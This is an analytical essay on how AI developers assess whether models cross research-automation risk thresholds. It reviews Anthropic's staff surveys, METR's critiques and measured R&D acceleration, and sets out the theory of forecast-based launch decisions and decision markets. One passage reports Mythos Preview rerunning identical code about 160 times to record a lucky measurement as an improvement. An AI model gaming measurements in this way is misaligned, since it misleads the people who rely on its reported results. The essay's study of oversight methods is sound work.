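Anthropic asked its staff about the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, which it launched in February 2026. One of the company's thresholds at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had built tests of research skill, reasoning that a model which failed them couldn't be near the threshold.

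Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, a model must make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a 427-fold speedup with experimental "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. That was more than twice the speedup the model achieved with the usual setup.

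Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic based its conclusion "primarily on an internal survey" of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. To answer, they had to forecast what colleagues could get out of the model by May, as well as judge what it could already do.

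Anthropic chose people to survey from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. The company acknowledged a drawback to the new selection, since people who seldom use a model can't judge it well.

At first, 11 of the 16 thought a replacement unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Some of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that fit poorly with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 out of 16.

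The respondents' comments were more informative than the count. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and had seen it finish a week's work in less than a day with some guidance. But they found that it struggled to revise its plans, lost track of large codebases and lacked the taste to choose simple solutions.

Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, and expected "with high probability" that near-future models could cross it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thought the release was right but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down".

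### METR's objections

Anthropic cited the survey again in the Risk Report it published the same month, to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low". It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold as defined. METR then reviewed this part of the Risk Report, with access to the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations.

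One of the main objections in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns the answers staff could choose from, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 49% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

The survey could not distinguish a 40% chance that the model met the threshold from a 1% chance, though the two call for quite different precautions. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, each would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though any average of the estimates would be 40%. The results would have been the same if all 16 had put the chance at 1%, or if 15 had put it at 1% and one, who had spent the month building better scaffolding, had put it at 49%, for a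 mean of 4%.

In the first case, the correct combined probability could be above 50% even though all 16 people answered "unlikely", if each had started out thinking such an ability very improbable and had reached 40% on different evidence. Their evidence would then add up like the two coin flips described earlier.

METR rated the lack of finer options a significant issue, meaning one that creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion. It gave the same rating to its doubts about whether staff can judge AI's effect on their work. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people answer such questions accurately, especially when they have to guess the most that anyone could get out of a model they have barely used. For example, a respondent who had seen only the usual setup would have missed the experimental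 scaffolding that doubled the model's score on the speedup test.

METR considered the follow-up conversations a minor issue. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than in a survey, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed hard. The follow-ups could also bias the count. Some employees might have answered "likely" because they imagined an easier job, and others "unlikely" because they imagined a senior scientist's job. Anthropic looked only for the first kind of mistake, so the number of worried answers could fall but not rise. Asking people to explain surprising answers is good practice, and Anthropic could have kept it fair by also questioning some of the 11.

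One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them with the rest. In the summary of its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. To be accurate, Anthropic would have had to report that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a conversation, and that one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, since the Risk Report had left out the word "modest".

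The survey's wording was also slanted. Its title referred to the safety level at stake, and its opening line told staff that their answers were a main input to the decision. METR thought mentioning the purpose was acceptable but could nudge people towards ruling the threshold out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could anchor respondents on a low estimate.

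METR proposed changes to the survey that would take little effort. Anthropic could add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It could also survey more people, report how much access respondents had to the model and for how long, and word the questions neutrally. METR also recommended collecting other evidence alongside the survey, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient and how much the company spends on research.

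Anthropic could also have scored percentage forecasts, at least in principle. If no replacement was possible by May, a 40% forecast would receive a Brier score of 0.16 and a 1% forecast 0.0001. In practice the question was hard to settle, because Anthropic gave staff an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on February 24, and its engineers then had little reason to spend three months finding out how much scaffolding could improve Opus 4.6.

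Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become much faster, and every respondent could still correctly answer that the model could not replace a colleague.

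Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original Risk Report. The months of public use could not have helped Anthropic in February, because they came after the launch. (METR worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing.)

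The survey clearly influenced Anthropic's formal finding, since the company named it as the primary basis. Anthropic had set no pass mark, although it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers from most parts of the company. The survey's influence on the release is much less clear, because Anthropic would probably have launched Opus 4.6 whatever the 16 people thought. Crossing the threshold would have required a security standard that the model already met and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write such an argument for every model stronger than Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on subjective assessments of ability.

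### Eighteen employees and Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the survey in April 2026 for Mythos Preview, with 18 people. One respondent thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after follow-up conversations, as they had in February, but it published the answers without holding any.

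That is better practice, but it makes the two surveys hard to compare. In February, five of 16 people (31%) initially thought that a replacement was likely or already possible. In April, five of 18 (28%) put the chance at 50% or higher. The published result rose from zero to 28%, even though the initial answers barely changed.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had changed the threshold in a new version of its policy to AI that could either substitute for the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey questions were still about entry-level staff. Anthropic regarded the answers as consistent with a model that had neither ability, but they were only indirect evidence of whether it could double the pace of progress. Because the threshold had changed, nobody could properly check February's forecast that models would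 soon cross the old one.

Anthropic also now based its finding chiefly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer rather than on the survey. The officer had talked to employees and watched how they worked, and thought the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to make clear to outsiders, and published a few of the model's failures as illustrations. In one, the model reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement that it could record as an improvement.

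In a sense the officer also produced a combined forecast, by listening to many people and weighing what they said. This has advantages over a survey with three boxes, because the officer can ask for reasons and discount people who haven't used the model much. But nobody else can see how much weight each opinion received, or find out later whose opinions deserved more. The published failures don't provide that information, since a model that makes strange mistakes may still speed up research a great deal.

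Nor did the survey decide who could use Mythos Preview, since Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking abilities.

### What "four times as productive" means

Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had increased its employees' productivity about fourfold. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant. Redwood wanted to know the exact question, how long people had spent on it, and whether Anthropic's leaders believed the answer.

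The size of the reported speedup depends heavily on how it is defined. Staff who report a fourfold speedup might mean that they do their present tasks four times faster than they could without AI, even though they would never have bothered with some of those tasks before. A more demanding definition is that AI helps the company as much as if every employee could do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, at four times the speed. Redwood doubted that Anthropic had reached a fourfold speedup in this second sense, and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55. METR (2026) found a similar gap in a survey of technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the increase in the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times.

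Relating staff productivity to the threshold also requires a theory of how research turns into progress. In Redwood's simple version, making staff four times as fast speeds up algorithmic research only about 2.15 times (4^0.55), because research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast, and staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast for progress to be twice as fast.

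The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Fourfold productivity makes progress about 1.3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3 and about 2.1 times as fast with 0.7, which is over Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress through this channel would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it saw. Two people could therefore accept the same survey answer and disagree about whether the company had exceeded its threshold.

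Redwood and METR also differ on whom to ask. METR wanted a larger sample, while Redwood was less interested in an unbiased sample than in employees who understand the definitions in detail and care about forecasting. Ideally, Redwood wanted a third party to question these employees at several companies. The approaches suit different questions, because ordinary staff are the best judges of whether a model can do their jobs today. Forecasting what it could do with three months of engineering requires people who have tried to improve it. Anthropic could survey both groups and publish the answers separately.

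### From staff polls to measured progress

Staff estimates kept rising after April. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model in October reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

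The table compares these reports with other evidence about the pace of Anthropic's progress. The third column applies Redwood's formula to the staff figures, treating them as true increases in the speed of all work.

| Model staff were using | Productivity staff reported | Pace of progress this would imply | Pace judged from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | 2x (median) | 1.3x | Roughly steady |
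| Mythos Preview (April) | 4x | 1.8x | Above trend, but not because of AI |
| Mythos 5 (mid-2026) | about 6x | 2.1x | Just under 2x |
| Best internal model (October) | about 12x | 2.9x | About 2x |

The staff were right that AI was helping more and more, but either their answers or the formula overstated the effect. The questions and respondents also changed between rows, so the figures do not form a proper series.

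Anthropic's later system cards estimated the pace of progress itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reports that the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times and the Haiku 5.5 card about 1.7 times. These estimates are much closer to what the threshold is about than a poll on replacing junior colleagues.

METR produced the most thorough estimate. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times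 plausible.

METR gave the Slack polls very little weight because employees had answered them with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's estimate relied more on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

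Other ways of analysing the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. It cautioned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

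The headline figure is itself a pooled judgement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was likely progressing about twice as fast. "Most", like "0 of 16", does not show how strongly the others disagreed, although METR's range shows how uncertain the group was.

Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They knew AI research well but lacked Anthropic's internal data, and they missed a change that the company's employees could see in their daily work. A panel made up only of outsiders might have made the same mistake.

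Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing the causes of the speedup would make the danger worse (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The same objection could apply to a forecasting panel, because its members would need the confidential data to forecast well and the public would have to take their reasons on trust.

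### The threshold finding of November 2026

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

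In this case the published sentence obscured the probability, as the survey had in February. A reader of the public report would have thought the threshold was far off, while the company's researchers thought it might already have been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, in a passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

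The later measurements did not settle the question either. Treating METR's interval for the index as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that progress had more than doubled. But after reading the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

On November 10, five days after METR published its two reports, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because it applies if staff "observe or expect" the doubling.

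This is the case in which a forecast most clearly had an effect. Anthropic says it did not base the finding on its observations of current models, so it must have relied heavily on its expectations. But the finding concerned the company's status under its own policy, not whether to launch a particular model. It triggers the rules on outside review and on competitors' safeguards that depend on the threshold.

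METR's work may have prompted the finding, but the timing alone can't establish that. McCandlish had said on November 5 that Anthropic was preparing its own analysis of where it stood under the policy. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose a risk early. METR also made a forecast in its assessment. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this and had changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times.

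Anthropic's word "expects" ordinarily means "thinks more likely than not", so a group that put the chance of the doubling at 40% would not expect it. That is an odd rule for an early warning. Anthropic wrote in April that it wanted the threshold to take effect in the first stages of a feedback loop, before AI speeds up its own development to an extreme degree. For that purpose, a 20% chance might be enough to act on. Anthropic could choose such a figure in advance and ask each researcher how likely the company's test index is to grow at more than twice the old rate over the next year. Unlike the question about Opus 4.6 and its scaffolding, this one would have an answer after a year.

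## What theory says about deciding by forecast

A company that wants a forecast to trigger some action has to choose a threshold, such as 20%. The right threshold depends on what the company and everyone else would gain from a launch and what they could lose.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a launch would bring benefits worth $200 million, and the feared harm would cost $10 billion. If launching raises the chance of harm by one percentage point, it adds an expected cost of $100 million (1% of $10 billion), which is less than the benefit. If it raises the chance by three points, the added expected cost is $300 million, and the company should hold the model back. The break-even increase is two points, the benefit divided by the cost of the harm.

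As a formula, the company should release the model if

B > (p₁ − p₀) × C

where B is the benefit, C is the cost of the harm, p₁ is the probability of harm if the company releases the model, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. Dividing by C gives the break-even point: release if p₁ − p₀ is less than B/C.

A company that looks only at p₁ may hold back a model it should release or release one it should hold back. If criminals can already use a rival's model, the chance of a serious attack might be 12% with the launch and 11% without it. The launch adds only one percentage point, so the company should go ahead. If the chance is 4% with the launch and 0.5% without it, the launch adds 3.5 points and the company should wait. A rule against releasing any model with p₁ above 10% would block the first launch and allow the second.

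For the same reason, the question should cover a given kind of attack with any model. If forecasters estimate only the chance of an attack attributed to this particular model, the estimate without a launch is automatically zero, and the comparison overstates the launch's effect by including attacks that criminals would otherwise have carried out with another tool.

Asking for both probabilities also helps because a forecaster who overestimates each by the same amount still gets the difference right. But if the errors are independent and about two percentage points each, the panel will struggle to detect a difference of one point.

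The same arithmetic can compare several options. In the earlier example, the chance of serious misuse was 4% with a safeguarded public release and 3% with access for selected users. At $10 billion per incident, the extra percentage point adds $100 million in expected costs, so the public release has to bring at least $100 million more in benefits than access for selected users.

For the worst harms, the break-even point is very small. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage would be $200 billion, a launch worth $200 million breaks even when it raises the probability of that harm by 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in 1,000. A panel would have to tell 0.05% from 0.2%, and doing so barely improves a forecaster's Brier score.

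The increase in risk a company would tolerate also depends on whose losses it counts. A company that counts only its own losses, and expects to pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion in damage, would tolerate an increase of 20 points instead of two, and more accurate forecasts wouldn't correct that.

### Advice, trigger or limit

A forecast can serve as advice, a trigger for further review, or a binding limit. As advice, it goes to executives along with test results and written arguments, and they can disregard it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already has this advisory role, although it gives a recommendation rather than a probability.

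A trigger commits the company to investigate further, but not to cancel the launch, so it should be much more sensitive than a limit. Suppose a model is either sound, with a 1% chance of causing the $10 billion harm, or flawed, with a 20% chance, and withholding it prevents the harm entirely. Releasing a sound model brings an expected net gain of $100 million, while releasing a flawed one brings an expected net loss of $1.8 billion. If no further review is possible, the company should withhold the model once the chance that it is flawed exceeds about 5%. But if a review costs $20 million, detects four in five flawed models and never flags a sound one, it is worth doing once that chance exceeds about 1.4%.

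A binding limit stops the company from releasing the model if the forecast is above a set figure. That protects the decision from executives eager to launch. It also means nobody can correct a bad forecast, and it gives everyone with a stake in the launch a reason to influence the number.

### Hanson's case for decision markets

Robin Hanson, who devised the market scoring rule, proposes in *Futarchy* that citizens "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when betting market prices clearly implied that it would raise that measure.

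Hanson argues that many nations are poor because they adopted policies that knowledgeable people could see were bad. Putting those people in charge would not solve this, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A market instead pays anyone who can correct its price. People who know they are not experts stay out, and people who wrongly think they are experts lose money until they leave. Hanson's evidence includes racetrack odds that improved on the experts' predictions, and markets that consistently beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

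In *My Best Idea* (2026), on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson traces decision markets to an April 1996 post that combined the older ideas that speculative markets are good at collecting information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a specific decision. On this view, a market on whether AI will cause a disaster by 2035 is much less useful than a pair of markets on what will happen if a company does or doesn't launch a model next month. Hanson acknowledges the details need trial and error, and says few organisations have been willing to try because their decisions are usually quite political.

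In an AI company's version, the board might define success as the model's value to users minus the damage from misuse over the following year. Traders would then estimate that figure for each release option. Hanson thinks GDP may be a good enough measure of success for nations, since it is fairly easy to tell a rich country from a poor one afterwards. No comparable measure exists for an AI launch, and much of the damage might stay hidden.

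His preferred demonstration avoids this difficulty. He told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014) that about $1 million would pay for setting up markets on large companies' share prices, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. That decision is clearly defined, and its results are visible fairly soon. An AI model's launch date is also clearly defined, but serious misuse may take years to appear.

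Ordinary market prices can sometimes be used to answer a conditional question roughly. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) compares changes in the Democrats' chance of winning an election with changes in the chance that their candidate, Platner, would drop out. It infers that he was lowering their chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. The same method could be applied to an AI launch. Suppose news raises the chance of a launch from 50% to 90%, and the price of a $1 contract on a serious AI incident rises from 10 to 12 cents. The 40-point rise in the chance of launch has added two points to the chance of an incident, so the launch itself would add five (2 ÷ 0.4). This works only if the news changed nothing except the chance of launch. It fails if the news was that the model had passed its safety tests, because that also changes how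 risky a launch is expected to be. Hanson's markets don't need this inference because people trade directly on the outcome under each condition.

### Why a conditional price can mislead

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the company releases the model and serious harm follows, and the exchange returns everyone's money if there is no release. The price then measures how likely harm is in the cases where the company chooses to release. That can be very different from how likely a release is to cause harm.

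In the earlier example, the model is either sound (a 1% chance of harm) or flawed (20%). Traders think it is sound with probability 80%. The company's private tests reveal which it is, and the company releases only sound models. Traders know this, so the price of "harm given release" is 1 cent. If the model is flawed, the company won't release it and the traders will get their money back.

An executive sees that the market price implies a 1% risk, concludes that the expensive tests are unnecessary, and relies on the price instead. The company now releases the model whether or not it is flawed, so the risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. The traders' price was correct for a company that ran the tests, but it stopped being correct when the company used it to replace them. With a break-even point of two percentage points, the company would have launched a model it should have withheld.

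The bias can also make a precaution look dangerous. Suppose restricting access cuts the risk of harm by three quarters, to 0.25% for a sound model and 5% for a flawed one, and the company releases sound models fully and restricts flawed ones. The market will price harm at 1% given full release and 5% given restricted access, so the restriction appears to make harm five times as likely. If the company therefore released everything fully, the risk would be 4.8%, compared with 1.2% if it restricted everything.

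Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. He included it in the slides of a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, alongside thin trading and traders' incentives to distort prices.

### Why traders may misreport

A different problem is that traders can profit by steering the choice when prices determine it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two programmers is more likely, according to market prices, to finish a project on time. Prices put A's chance at 60% and B's at 80%. One trader agrees about B but has good reason to think A's chance is 70%.

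If the trader honestly raises A's figure to 70%, the manager still hires B, so the market on A is void and the trader earns nothing for the information. The trader can do better by also pushing B's figure below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the trader is rewarded for improving A's forecast. The trader loses nothing on the false forecast about B, because nobody will find out how B would have done. The manager ends up with the candidate whose true figure is ten percentage points lower.

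The same thing could happen with release options. An employee who has discovered that the public version's filters are better than people think earns nothing from the discovery if the company restricts access, so the employee has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of restricted access.

Othman and Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. Chen and colleagues recount that the pair studied a decision-maker who always picks the option with the best forecast. With a single expert, the decision-maker can design payments that give the expert a reason to reveal the best option. When several experts forecast in turn, no scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is each expert's best strategy, even if each considers only the payment for the current forecast.

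Chen and colleagues proved that incentives for honesty of this kind are possible only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two people who disagree only about that option will receive the same payments whatever they say about it, so no payment scheme can give both of them a positive reason to be truthful.

The proposed remedy is for the company to choose partly at random and divide each forecast's score by the probability it had given to the chosen option. If an option has a 1% chance, forecasts about it count 100 times as much when the company chooses it. Each forecast therefore has an average weight of 1 (0.01 × 100), so traders have the same stake in every option and gain nothing by steering the choice.

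The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse according to the forecasts. Chen and colleagues concede that this is "simply not credible" for the manager in their example, who wants the faster programmer. It is even less credible for an AI company. In the example above, releasing a model that the market is confident is flawed loses $1.8 billion on average, so a 1% chance of release costs an expected $18 million. If the harm is $200 billion instead, that 1% chance costs about $400 million. The people who might be hurt wouldn't accept that risk in exchange for better forecasts, and traders would doubt that the company would go through with the release, which would remove their incentive to be honest.

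Making the chance smaller doesn't solve the problem. At one in 10,000, someone who would have won $100 in an ordinary market has to win $1 million if the unlikely option is drawn. The company's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises the same objection and proposes avoiding randomness by having experts forecast a proxy. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the randomised design to contract trading but still gives every option a positive probability.

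A company could rule out dangerous options before the market opens and randomise only among the acceptable ones, for example between two sets of filters that its reviewers consider equally safe. That seems reasonable, but the market can't help the company decide which options are too dangerous to include.

Even this design assumes that traders care only about their winnings. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) calls that assumption "patently false" in many real uses, including markets inside companies. A $200 forecasting prize won't much sway an employee whose shares would gain $50,000 from a successful launch, or one who thinks the launch could kill people.

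### The dispute over futarchy

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has argued against decision markets since *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), which uses the example of a treaty to cut carbon emissions. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight compares conditional prices to medical statistics. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they also tend to be richer and thinner, so the difference in death rates doesn't show what a supplement would do.

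A decision can also reveal something about the person who makes it. If Tesla's chair fired Elon Musk, traders might infer that she wanted to hurt him and would damage the company in other ways. The share price conditional on the firing could then be low even if a new chief executive would do better. Similarly, if an AI company released a model without its usual filters, traders might conclude that it was desperate for revenue and cutting corners elsewhere.

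Hanson's usual answer is to let the market make the decision, so that the choice reveals no information that isn't already in the price. Dynomight objects with the example of a bent coin that you think has a 40% chance of landing heads. You can buy a contract that pays $1 on heads, but a computer will first scan the coin, and you get your money back unless the true chance is above 50%. The contract is worth at least 50 cents to you, because you keep it only if the true chance is above 50%. A market works like a less reliable scanner. If other traders may learn bad news and cancel the option, it is worth bidding more than you think the option deserves.

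This can even put the options in the wrong order. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of heads, and coin B is rigged to land the same way on every flip, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders expect to learn which way B is rigged before trading ends, they will pay more for B, even though A is more likely to land heads, because they get a refund if B turns out to be rigged for tails.

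Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this as a real market, with B's nature to be revealed a day before the close. B's price rose to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The newsletter accepts the result but calls the set-up an edge case, comparable to gerrymandering in a democracy. The set-up requires, among other things, that important information come out before the market settles.

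Hanson replies similarly in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises when new information appears after traders set a price but before the decision. In Bailey's market, the price was right by the time of the decision, when everyone knew what B was. Dynomight had therefore proposed a harder version, in which each day brings a one-in-30 chance that the market ends at once and an equal chance that everyone learns what B is. Hanson agrees that in this version B's price is too high even when the decision is made.

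There is an even chance that B's nature is revealed before the market closes. If B starts as the favourite and has a probability q of always landing heads, its fair price is 2q/(1 + q). At q = 59%, that is 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A, and choosing B lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But B would still have the higher price at q = 45%, when choosing it would lower the chance of heads by 15 points.

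Hanson proposes solving this by opening a new market just before each possible decision, with the choices A, B or "decide later". Traders would then no longer have to price in information that might arrive between their bets and the decision. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* adds that people with access to the decision-maker's information should trade, or that the company should reveal the information to everyone. It also argues that the problem is rare overall, because a conditional price differs from the causal effect only when the decision draws on information that the price lacks.

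These remedies work in the example of the sound and flawed models. If traders see the private test results before the company reads the price, they will put the probability of harm at 1% for a sound model and 20% for a flawed one. But the exception Hanson describes is close to normal practice at AI companies. Tests continue until shortly before launch, executives see results that others don't, and some results are too dangerous to show to many traders. A company could restrict trading to staff with full access, which leaves few traders, or accept a price that doesn't reflect the most important evidence.

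Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve, which is less harmful than randomly adopting bad ones. For an AI company, this is safe because it means occasionally holding back a good model. But it mainly improves the estimate of what happens if a model isn't released. If the company still releases only models that pass its private tests, the price of "harm given release" stays at 1%.

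Another defence of futarchy, *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, proposes settling bets in only 0.1% of cases, when a lottery picks the decision without regard to prices or evidence. In the other 99.9%, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker can use the prices freely. This would give the correct 4.8% in the example, because bets on a release would settle only when the lottery required the company to release the model, whatever its tests showed. The same rule makes the proposal unacceptable, because a company would occasionally have to release a model it knew to be flawed.

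The scheme would also require the organiser to promise $10 million to make a 0.1% chance of payment as attractive as a $10,000 subsidy, though according to the post, an insurer could cover this for little more than $10,000. Some commenters doubted that traders would tie up money in bets that almost never count.

The Manifold newsletter points out that ordinary conditional markets have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a contract on whether a model will cause harm if released sells for 8 cents, and a trader thinks it is worth 5. Selling it ties up 92 cents for a year to earn 3 cents on average, a return of about 3.3%. If there is only a 50% chance that the company releases the model, the return falls to 1.6%. A savings account at 4% would earn more, so the wrong price can persist.

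How much the disagreement matters depends on how a company uses the price. One reader of Dynomight's post argued that overbidding pays only while an option looks unlikely to win, because someone whose own bid would put the option into effect can't count on a refund. On that view, the best option may still win even if the prices for the others are wrong. Dynomight offers the two coins as a counterexample. A release decision requires more than a ranking, though, because the company has to compare the size of the added risk with the break-even point.

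Dynomight and Hanson agree more about advisory markets than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets but would treat them sceptically, as one piece of evidence, like observational statistics. Hanson has also warned that advisory prices can be seriously distorted when decision-makers know things that traders don't.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose a panel gives a 15% chance of serious misuse, the company improves its filters in response, and no serious misuse occurs. The panel gets a worse Brier score (0.0225) than someone who said 1% (0.0001), even though its warning worked.

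With a binding limit, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the risk of misuse is 15% if the company releases a model and 1% if it doesn't, and the company will withhold the model whenever an ordinary market puts that risk above 10%. At a price of 12%, the company withholds the model and the true risk is 1%, while at 8% it releases the model and the true risk is 15%. The only stable price is 10%, and it is stable only if the company then chooses unpredictably, releasing the model about 64% of the time. An outsider who saw the market settle at 10% would learn the company's limit but nothing about the model.

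Stock markets show a weaker version of this effect. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* argues that after Donald Trump announced new tariffs, prices fell much less than they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to stay. Traders correctly anticipated that a fall would push the government to reverse course. Prices still fell a lot because Trump might have ignored the fall.

Conditional questions remove part of the problem. The company can ask for the chance of misuse if it releases this version of the model, with these filters, on this date, and score the answers only if it does exactly that. If it improves the filters, it cancels the old question and asks the panel a new one. The panel gets no score for the warning that led to the change, although the company can record that the warning came first.

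Forecasts about competitors can fulfil themselves. If a leaked forecast gives a 70% chance that a rival will launch within a month, a company may hurry its own launch, and the rival may then hurry too. OpenAI feared that kind of acceleration before GPT-4. Adding a condition to the forecast question can't prevent this, because publishing the forecast itself changes people's behaviour.

### Disasters after which nobody gets paid

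Prediction markets are especially poor at measuring the largest risks. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worthless to its buyer, who can never collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives pays out in every case where the buyer could use the money, so its price should be close to $1, apart from interest, whether the true risk is 0.01% or 30%.

A smaller disaster distorts prices less. If traders think there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe but only one chance in five that the exchange could pay afterwards, they will value a $1 contract on it at about 1 cent instead of 5 cents. Scored polls have the same weakness. If a catastrophe would leave no one to score the forecasts, a forecaster who always says 0% will never be marked wrong.

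One way around this is for an optimist to lend a pessimist $100 today, which the pessimist repays with a premium in a year if the catastrophe hasn't happened. At a 5% risk, a fair repayment would be about $105 even without interest. But ordinary interest and the risk of default are about as large as that premium, so one can infer little about a risk of 0.1% from the terms of the loan.

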